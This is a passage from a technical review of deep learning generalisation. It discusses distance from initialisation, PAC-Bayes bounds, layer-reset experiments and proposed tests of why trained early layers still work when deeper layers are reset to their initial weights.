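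The negative result has exceptions. In a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the deeper layers, which were robust to resets, had also moved a smaller adjusted distance. But the largest changes to individual weights in those layers were big, so the result depended on how distance was measured. In ResNet50, the critical layers had moved only slightly further than the others, and the relationship was less clear with weight decay and batch normalisation.

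Both results can be correct, because these experiments compare different layers of one network, whereas Wang and Yang compare the same layer in different networks. For example, in a network trained on true labels, the first layer might move by 5 and the last by 8, even though only the first is critical. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the first might move by 6 and the last by 16. Ranking layers by distance would pick the wrong one as critical in the true-label network, but the increase in the last layer's distance from 8 to 16 would still go with more memorisation.

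Comparing how far different layers have moved from initialisation is difficult partly because layers differ in size. In a network with 784 inputs, 256 units per layer and ten classes, the first layer has about 200,000 weights and the output layer has 2,560. If every weight changes by 0.01, the first layer moves by 4.5 and the output layer by 0.5. Dividing by the square root of the number of weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes the effect of size. The result still doesn't show whether the layer moved in a direction that affects the network's predictions, which can be tested by resetting the layer.

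A layer's effect on the generalisation gap also differs from its importance for accuracy. A first layer that detects useful shapes is critical but need not cause overfitting, while a last layer that has adapted to wrong labels can lower the training loss and raise the test loss. Wang and Yang's positive result concerns overfitting, so it does not show that distance is a good measure of which layers a network needs. They leave open why the trained early layers still work with deeper layers that have been reset.

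### Distance for the whole network

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from initialisation for all layers together. They trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the width, the number of examples and the share of random labels. The distance stayed about the same or fell as the networks became wider, rising at most slightly for very wide ones. It grew with the share of random labels, and this growth was steeper for larger training sets.

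This gives distance from initialisation an advantage over distance from zero. In a layer with H inputs and H outputs, the squared length of the initial weights grows roughly in proportion to H, so measures based on distance from zero grow with width even before training. An untrained network's generalisation gap is small at any width because the network has not used the data. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that a norm that ignores the random starting point may be of little use for explaining generalisation.

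They could prove only part of what such an explanation needs. For networks without nonlinear functions between the layers, they showed that the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks within a fixed distance of the initial weights does not depend on the width, apart from logarithmic factors. For ordinary networks, using the initial weights as the reference point tightens an existing PAC-Bayes bound by a factor of √H, but the bound still depends on the width.

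The distance also grew with the number of training examples m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4. With four times as many examples, the squared distance is two to three times as large. If the noise tolerance stays the same, the Gaussian penalty per example falls to between 50% and 76% of its old value. More data would still tighten the bound, but much more slowly than if the distance did not change.

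The finding about width does not hold for every training method. In the four ResNet18 networks of Chatterji and colleagues, the squared distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 1,409 to 5,365 as the layers became eight times as wide. Weight decay, which they used, is probably part of the reason. It pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their random initial values, whose total squared length is greater in a wide network.

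Nagarajan and Kolter left open why SGD keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* still listed both questions as open in 2021.

### Tests on thousands of networks

Most of these studies vary only one or two things about the networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that this can mislead. For example, width might affect both a measure and the generalisation gap without any causal link between the two. They also call training with different shares of random labels an artificial way to create variation. Wang and Yang varied width and the share of random labels in their experiments.

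Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 measures. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, using three values for each, which gave 2,187 combinations for CIFAR-10. They repeated the tests on SVHN. They stopped training every network at the same low loss so that differences in fit could not predict the generalisation gap.

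The table shows Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. The "one setting" columns average τ over groups of networks that differ in a single setting, which removes some accidental correlations. A useful measure should have a clearly positive τ.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, one setting | SVHN, all | SVHN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
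| Squared distance from zero | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred on the initial weights | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred on zero | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Sensitivity to noise, without a distance | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, networks that moved further from their initial weights tended to generalise better. The correlation between distance and the generalisation gap was strongly negative when dropout (−0.83), learning rate (−0.72) or weight decay (−0.67) varied, and positive only when depth did (0.53). It was still negative among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay does not explain the result.

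A likely explanation is that dropout and high learning rates make training noisier. The noise moves the weights further but also tends to reduce overfitting. The distance includes movement from both noise and memorisation, so its meaning depends on the training method. Nagarajan and Kolter kept the training method largely fixed when they changed the labels, so they could find that random labels increase the distance.

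The last row of the table is also some evidence against using the initial weights as a reference point. Its measure uses only the amount of noise that raises the training error to 10%, yet on CIFAR-10 it ranks networks much better than the PAC-Bayes measure that also includes the distance from initialisation. This doesn't contradict the PAC-Bayes theorem, since an upper bound can be valid without ranking networks correctly. Dziugaite and Roy's argument for centring the prior on w₀ was also about how tight the bound is, and they optimised a posterior for each network, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

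The measure with the highest correlation on CIFAR-10 (0.48) does not use distance from initialisation. It is based on the worst-case change in the weights, relative to their sizes, that a network can tolerate. Rescaling neighbouring layers without changing any prediction alters the distance from initialisation, but not the size of a change relative to the weights.

An average can also hide serious failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its worst predictions. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of settings. For pairs of combinations that differed in one setting, they checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which would have the larger generalisation gap. These included the distance from initialisation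 and PAC-Bayes measures centred on the initial weights.

Each measure had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong with every random seed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Many were wrong about the effect of changing depth in most cases, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. Width was hard to test because it changed the generalisation gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

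The standard is severe because a single failure among thousands of comparisons disqualifies a measure. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope. They also ran a second test, in which a measure had to predict the size of the gap after one common rescaling. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and PAC-Bayes measures based on noise tolerance were among the better ones.

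Later work has not restored confidence in a universal measure. In 2025, Zhang and Louis argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, and those they scored include a PAC-Bayes measure that uses the initial weights as its reference. Gastpar and colleagues' impossibility theorems give a theoretical reason to expect this.

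## Why trained early layers still work with deeper layers reset to initialisation

Plain networks trained on MNIST keep most of their accuracy when a single deeper layer is reset to its initial weights. This is unexpected because all the layers change together during training, so one would expect a trained early layer to depend on the trained layers above it. Wang and Yang left open why deeper layers need to stay near their initial weights while early layers can move further from theirs, and why trained early layers work so well with the initial weights of deeper ones.

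Researchers have suggested several explanations, but no published study compares them directly, so the calculations, predictions and proposed experiments below are new reasoning except where a source is cited.

### The bound rewards cooperation but does not predict it

Wang and Yang suggest treating the initial weights of the deeper layers as a prior. The PAC-Bayes bound is then tighter for a network that still works after those layers are reset, but the theorem does not imply that training will produce such a network.

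The PAC-Bayes bound also doesn't explain why the early layers are the ones that move. With σ = 0.1, moving either the first or the last layer a distance of 5 from its initialisation adds 5²/(2 × 0.1²) = 1,250 nats to the KL divergence.

Cooperation between layers affects the bound only through the training error. In the MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, resetting the fourth layer to its initial weights did little harm, but re-randomising it ruined the network. If we centre the layer's prior and posterior both on the initial weights, or both on the new random weights, and give them equal variances, the layer's penalty is zero in either case. The two bounds then differ only because the training errors differ, and we have to run the networks to measure those errors.

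### Adaptation to the initial deeper weights

One explanation is that the early layers learned from error signals that had passed through the deeper layers' initial weights, and so adapted to that particular draw. A network with two layers and no nonlinear functions shows how this could work. Its first layer turns the input x into hidden values Ux, and its second turns those into class scores VUx. Write U₀ and V₀ for the initial weights, and ΔU and ΔV for the changes that training makes. Then

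VUx = V₀U₀x + V₀ΔUx + ΔVU₀x + ΔVΔUx.

Resetting the second layer removes the last two terms. The network still works if V₀ΔUx is large enough, so what the first layer learned must change the scores when passed through V₀.

Gradient descent makes this likely. Let r be the correct scores minus the network's scores for a training example x. With a squared loss, each step changes U by a small multiple of Vᵀrxᵀ, where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. If V stays near V₀, the total change in U is roughly V₀ᵀM, where M adds up the products rxᵀ over all the steps, multiplied by the step size. For a new input x,

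V₀ΔUx ≈ V₀V₀ᵀMx.

Here Mx is a list of scores. Each training example contributes its past errors to these scores, weighted by its similarity to x. Suppose there are 512 hidden units and the entries of V₀ are independent with variance 1/512. Then the diagonal entries of V₀V₀ᵀ are close to 1 and the others are typically about 0.044 in size, so the initial second layer passes on Mx almost unchanged.

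If we replace V with a new draw V₁, the scores contain V₁V₀ᵀMx instead. All the entries of V₁V₀ᵀ are typically about 0.044 in size and have random signs, so very little of the learned signal survives. This would explain why re-randomisation ruins a plain network but a reset does not.

The output layer provides the best evidence for this account. Mason-Williams and colleagues found an average error of about 10% after resetting it. A random output layer contains no information about which of its ten outputs stands for the digit 7. If the network still classifies most pictures of a 7 correctly, the earlier layers must have learned to produce hidden values that give the 7 output a high score under its initial weights. The error signal promotes this by pushing the hidden values for a 7 towards the weights of that output.

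Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if its error signals travel back through fixed random weights instead of the transposed forward weights. In this method, called feedback alignment, the forward weights gradually align with the random ones, which makes the error signals useful. In ordinary training, deeper weights that hardly move similarly act as nearly fixed feedback, except that they match the forward weights from the start. The early layers adapt to them.

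### Signs and correlations

Mason-Williams and colleagues also combined reset with re-randomisation by drawing new values for a layer's weights but giving each weight its initial sign. Compared with fully random weights, this kept the layer's output closer to the original and made the network more accurate. They connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. In their view, the signs mark out pathways through the network that training does not change dramatically.

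The two-layer calculation suggests a simpler explanation. The initial weights were drawn uniformly from an interval around zero. If a weight keeps its initial sign but gets a new random magnitude, its correlation with its initial value is 0.75, so about three quarters of the learned signal would survive in the linear example.

One could test whether the signs themselves matter by setting the layer's weights to 0.75 times their initial values plus 0.66 times a new random draw. The correlation with the initial weights would again be 0.75, but about 22% of the signs would differ. If this layer did much worse than the one with the initial signs, that would support the lottery ticket reading.

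The adaptation account also requires V to stay near V₀, at least in its effects. For each layer, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often a unit was active in the original version but not the changed one, or the reverse. These mismatches were less common in reset layers than in re-randomised ones, and accuracy fell as mismatches increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.78. Chatterji and colleagues found that a ResNet18 had similar activation patterns before and after they reset a non-critical layer. A trained deeper layer therefore seems to behave much like its initial version, even if its weights have moved some distance.

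### Why the first layer is different

Adaptation does not explain why resetting the first layer does so much harm. The second layer learns from the hidden values it receives, so if U also stayed near U₀, the term ΔVU₀x would remain after resetting the first layer in the same way. Something else must make the first layer's changes more important.

Trained early layers may still work with reset deeper layers because only the first layer receives the raw input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes networks that learn features on tasks where the best predictions depend on a few directions in a high-dimensional input. During training, their first-layer weights grow along those directions. A random first layer mixes the useful directions with all the others, so the later layers would have to work from the mixture. Once the first layer has learned to select the useful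 directions, the deeper layers may have much less left to compute.

This would answer part of Wang and Yang's first question, but it does not show that deeper layers must stay close to initialisation. Their evidence for that is a link between the last layers' distance from initialisation and the generalisation gap, which they found only in plain fully connected networks.

### Separate contributions in wide networks

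In a very wide network, each layer may add a nearly separate term to the output. A linear approximation around the initial weights gives

score ≈ (score at initialisation) + (term from layer 1) + (term from layer 2) + …

In the linear approximation, each layer contributes a term equal to the change in its weights multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to those weights at initialisation. In the two-layer example, the approximation drops ΔVΔUx, the only term that involves both changes. Resetting a layer therefore removes only that layer's term.

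Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, the theory behind this approximation, in 2018. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) explains that it describes a "lazy regime", in which individual weights stay closer to their initial values during training in wider networks.

Width matters because the same movement is smaller relative to the initial weights in a wider layer. With the initial distribution used in the MNIST networks above, a square layer's initial weights have a total length of about 13 at a width of 512 and about 37 at a width of 4,096. A movement of 5 is therefore 38% of the initial length in the narrower layer and 14% in the wider one. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that wider fully connected networks tolerate single resets better.

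The linear account also explains why re-randomisation fails. The gradients for the other layers depend on the re-randomised layer's initial weights, so redrawing those weights changes the other layers' terms too. In the two-layer example, the first layer's term is V₀ΔUx, which was also responsible for adaptation. The two accounts therefore overlap, but the linear one is stronger because it also assumes that interactions between the layers' changes are negligible.

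### Margins and the failure of joint resets

That stronger claim runs into trouble when several layers go back at once. Suppose that a two-class network gives the correct class a lead, or margin, of 4.5. The first layer contributes 3.0, the second 0.8 and the third 0.7. These are the margins after different resets:

| Layers reset | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.7 |
| Third | 3.8 |
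| Second and third | 3.0 |
| First | 1.5 |

Resetting one or both of the deeper layers leaves the decision intact. In practice, however, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting all the deeper layers together ruined a plain MNIST network.

The example also gets the first layer wrong, since the decision survives its reset. Different numbers can fix one of these problems, but it is hard to fix both. Let f₀ be the margin before training, a the first layer's contribution and D the combined contribution of the deeper layers. The trained margin is

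m = f₀ + a + D.

If resetting the first layer makes the answer wrong, f₀ + D is negative. If resetting all the deeper layers makes it wrong, f₀ + a is negative. If both resets fail on the same example, adding the two inequalities gives f₀ + m < 0, which means the untrained network was wrong by more than the trained network is right. This should be rare, because untrained networks usually produce small scores and well-trained ones produce large margins.

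The layers' changes must therefore interact in networks where both resets fail on most examples. The interaction can be measured as a difference in margin. If the margin after resetting both deeper layers were −0.5 instead of the 3.0 expected without interaction, the interaction would account for the difference of 3.5.

In Wang and Yang's experiments, the distance from initialisation peaked at a different network width in each layer. They take this as a sign that each layer learns partly independently from the output of the layers before it, perhaps without complex relations across layers during optimisation. The collapse after joint resets makes complete independence unlikely.

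### Moving one layer along a line

Experiments that average two trained networks show a similar difference between changing one layer and changing many. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair differed in data order, initial weights or training data. Averaging all the weights of a pair gave a much higher loss than either network had, an increase known as a barrier. Averaging just one layer, and taking the others from one of the networks, produced no barrier.

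They explain this with a toy loss, (1 − w₁w₂)², in which each layer has a single weight. The settings (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both have a loss of zero. If we start from the first setting and average only the second weight across the two settings, we get (0.5, 1.25), which has a loss of 0.14. Averaging both weights gives a loss of 0.32. Averaging only the first gives a loss of 2.25, so changing a single layer is not always safe, even in this toy example.

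The output of a network without nonlinear functions is linear in any one layer's weights if the others stay fixed. A squared loss is therefore convex in each layer separately, though not in all of them together. Convexity means that the loss between two settings of a layer never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at those settings. If both settings have a low loss, so does every setting between them. In the toy example, both have a low loss only when the other weight suits both. Resetting a layer works only if the loss is low at its initial weights, and convexity doesn't determine whether it is.

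Averaging and resetting also differ in which layers matter. When Adilova and colleagues averaged growing groups of layers, the middle layers caused the barrier, not the first or last. In plain networks, the first layer is the one that cannot be reset without badly harming performance.

A steady fall in loss between the initial and trained weights is not evidence that the trained weights are adapted to that initialisation. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved all the weights of a small MNIST network along a straight line from initialisation to their trained values. The loss fell steadily, as it did when they started the line from other random draws. When the same network was trained on points arranged in spirals, both kinds of line had barriers, where the loss rises. In a ResNet18, some groups of layers had barriers and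 others did not. They conclude that the shape of the path does not reliably indicate test accuracy.

### Random layers that preserve the classes

Another possibility is that the deeper layers hardly need training because random layers keep the classes apart. Raja Giryes, Guillermo Sapiro and Alex Bronstein proved in 2016 that networks with random Gaussian weights approximately preserve the geometry of their data, so that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. This would support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that many layers act much like fixed random transformations.

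A formula that Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009 shows how well this can work. Consider a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no constant terms, whose units apply max(x, 0). If two inputs are at an angle θ, their outputs are at an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / π.

One such layer reduces an angle of 10° to about 9.8° and an angle of 90° to about 71°. After three, the angles are about 9.5° and 53°. Pictures of the same digit that the first layer has placed close together therefore stay close, and different digits remain well apart.

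But this is equally true of any random draw. If the geometry were the whole explanation, re-randomising layers would do no more harm than resetting them to their initial values, but in fully connected networks it does.

Preserved distances between classes do not fully explain why the network still works, because later layers also depend on where each class lies. Suppose that two classes have the hidden values (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the output layer checks whether the first number is positive. A new draw of a hidden layer's weights might rotate these values to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The classes are as far apart as before, but the first number is now zero for both, so the output layer cannot distinguish them. Resetting the output layer is an even clearer problem for this explanation, since preserved distances do not determine which cluster gets which label.

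The geometry may still be part of the answer, since it explains why a random deeper layer need not destroy information. Later layers can still use that information because they have adapted to the random layer. One could test this by re-randomising a deeper layer and then retraining only the output layer. If most of the accuracy returned, the new random weights would have kept the classes separable and changed only their coordinates. Such a recovery is plausible, at least on CIFAR-10, because the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with frozen random blocks lost little accuracy when the remaining layers could adapt.

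### Skip connections around a changed layer

In residual networks and transformers, skip connections carry the signal past a changed layer, so later layers still receive it. If this explains why the network still works, resetting a layer and re-randomising it should have similar effects, and parts without a skip connection around them should be much more fragile.

Mason-Williams and colleagues' results for pre-trained models are mostly consistent with this. The table shows average accuracy after they re-randomised one part of each model. They tested a vision transformer on ImageNet and GPT-2 Large on predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles.

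| Part re-randomised | Skip connection around it | Vision transformer | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Patch or position embedding | no | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Attention, input | yes | 77.8% | 43.6% |
| Attention, output | yes | 77.5% | 43.0% |
| Feed-forward, first | yes | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| Feed-forward, second | yes | 71.8% | 42.4% |
| Classification layer | no | 0.1% | – |

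(The patch embedding turns pieces of a picture into lists of numbers, and the position embedding marks where each token stands in the text.)

Pythia-1B also fits, since its own initial weights worked barely better than newly drawn ones. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports that transformers can still do some kinds of task even when their layers run in a different order, so each reordered layer must be able to use signals that did not come from its usual predecessor.

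A skip connection does not always preserve accuracy when a layer is re-randomised. In a ResNet34 with an accuracy of 73.3%, re-randomising the first convolution of a residual block reduced accuracy to an average of 2.5%, and re-randomising the second reduced it to 36.4%. The skip connection still carries the signal past the block, but the block's output is then added to that signal, and a large enough error in the output can obscure it. Outdated averages in batch normalisation might cause such errors, as they may have done in the Conformers.

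The network's design also does not determine which layers are critical. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) re-randomised single layers in fifty models that shared the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet with different methods. They compared each model's predicted probabilities on 10,000 pictures before and after the change. A score of 0% means the probabilities did not change, and a score near 100% means the prediction was completely different.

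The first convolution and the classification layer were critical in every model, but no layer was unimportant in all of them. One convolution in the third stage had an average score of 36% but scored 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. Training on deliberately misleading images made layers in the first two stages more critical, and the effect grew with the strength of the alterations. Several self-supervised methods, which learn mainly from unlabelled images, left many layers in the last three stages unimportant.

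These differences are evidence against any explanation based only on skip connections or the geometry of random layers, since both are the same in all fifty models at the start. The training method must affect how much the network depends on each block. However, Gavrikov and colleagues used new random weights, so their experiment does not test whether a model adapts to its own initial weights.

They also compared each model's average score with its accuracy on ImageNet. If leaving more layers unused helped networks generalise, lower scores should go with higher accuracy. The rank correlation was −0.46 across all the models, but only −0.17 without the models trained on misleading pictures.

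### Early layers that settle first

The deeper layers may also have little left to learn by the time the early ones have finished. Adilova and colleagues cite several studies in which early layers converged before deeper ones. In 2023, Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues described a related "tunnel effect", in which the early layers of a deep network produce representations that a linear classifier can already separate by class, and the later layers mainly compress those representations.

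This matches Wang and Yang's finding that deeper layers began to contribute to the training loss only as the share of wrong labels grew. If the early layers can fit most of the correct labels, the remaining errors come largely from the wrong ones, and the deeper layers change mainly to fit those. Resetting the deeper layers would then remove more of what the network learned from wrong labels than from correct ones. But Maini and colleagues' results for ResNets and a vision transformer show that this doesn't hold in general.

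Researchers also disagree about why early layers converge first. Adilova and colleagues list three views: that early layers stay closer to their initial weights than deeper layers do, that the loss is smoother with respect to the early layers, and that the gradients reaching the early layers vanish as the loss falls. They point out that early layers might stop changing because they have reached a good state or because they no longer receive a useful signal. The first view also fits badly with the assumption Wang and Yang make in their question, that the early layers are the ones free to move.

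Early layers do not always settle quickly. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) tracked the direction of the early layers' weights in a ResNet-18 from one training step to the next and found that it kept changing substantially for a long initial phase.

Even if the early layers finish learning first, that alone doesn't explain why they work with reset deeper layers. Even a linear classifier would need training to read the classes from the early layers' output, and a reset layer has had none. The explanation therefore also requires the early layers to have adapted to the deeper layers' initial weights, V₀. Convergence order would help explain this adaptation, because if the early layers learn most of what they need while the deeper ones are still near V₀, nearly all of their error signals pass through weights close to V₀.

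### Swapping the draw midway through training

A direct test would change the deeper layers' draw during training. Start with a draw A for the deeper layers and train for a while. Then replace those layers with a new draw B and continue training the whole network. At the end, reset a deeper layer to its weights from A, from B or from an unrelated draw C. For a plain network, or for the residual blocks in the case of skip connections, the explanations predict:

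| Explanation | Reset to A | Reset to B | Reset to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the draw | poor | good | poor |
| Separate terms in a wide network | poor | good | poor |
| Preserved geometry alone | same as B | same as A | same as A |
| Skip connections | good | good | good |
| Early layers settle first | poor | depends on the time of the swap | poor |

The timing of the swap matters because the early layers can adapt to B only while they are still learning. After a late swap, the new deeper layers would have to adapt to the early ones instead, and resetting them to B would undo that adaptation. If resets to B worked equally well after early and late swaps, the order in which layers settle would probably not matter.

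*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest existing experiment. One method it tests trains a network in stages. After each stage, the method keeps the early blocks, draws new weights for all the layers above them, and continues training. It also rescales the early blocks' weights to their initial size and adds a normalisation layer above those blocks. It keeps more early blocks as training goes on.

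With no other protection against overfitting, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.5% to 61.0% on CIFAR-100. With well-tuned data augmentation, learning rates and weight decay, it made almost no difference (94.7% against 95.0%, and 77.5% against 77.9%). Early layers trained with one draw of the deeper layers can evidently work with another after further training. Resetting the deeper layers to A, B and C at the end of such a run would show whether the early layers' tolerance moves to the new draw.

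A proper comparison would need to control for the disruption caused by replacing some of the trained weights. Vlaar and Frankle took a trained ResNet-18, gave one of its four groups of layers random initial weights, and retrained the whole network on CIFAR-10. Its final accuracy was between 91.0% and 92.4%, and was lowest when they replaced the deepest group. They report that starting from such partly trained networks often led to lower accuracy than training from scratch.

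### Changing the feedback or the scale of the output

Feedback alignment, which sends the error signal to the first layer through a fixed random matrix B instead of Vᵀ, would allow an even sharper test of adaptation. In the two-layer example, the first layer's change is then about BM. Resetting the second layer to V₀ gives V₀BMx, which is almost zero because V₀ and B are unrelated. Replacing the second layer with Bᵀ gives BᵀBMx, which is close to Mx if B has the same scale as before. The adaptation account therefore predicts that the network would work better with Bᵀ, which was never used in its forward pass, than with the second layer's own initial weights. The explanations based on preserved geometry and convergence order do not predict this.

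One could test the linear account by varying how strongly the network learns features. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a larger output scale makes training closer to linear, even at finite width, while a smaller one promotes feature learning. One would train the same plain network at several output scales, measure how much each single reset lowers the margin, and add up these reductions. As training becomes more linear, the reduction from a joint reset should approach that sum, and the two failures that are nearly incompatible in a linear network should rarely occur together.

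Varying width alone is a weaker test, because wider networks might tolerate resets for other reasons. For example, wider random layers preserve angles more accurately. It would help to repeat the experiment with μP, a parameterisation that scales the initial weights and learning rates so that even very wide networks keep learning features. If tolerance to single resets grew just as fast with width under μP, the main reason could not be that weights barely move from their initial values.
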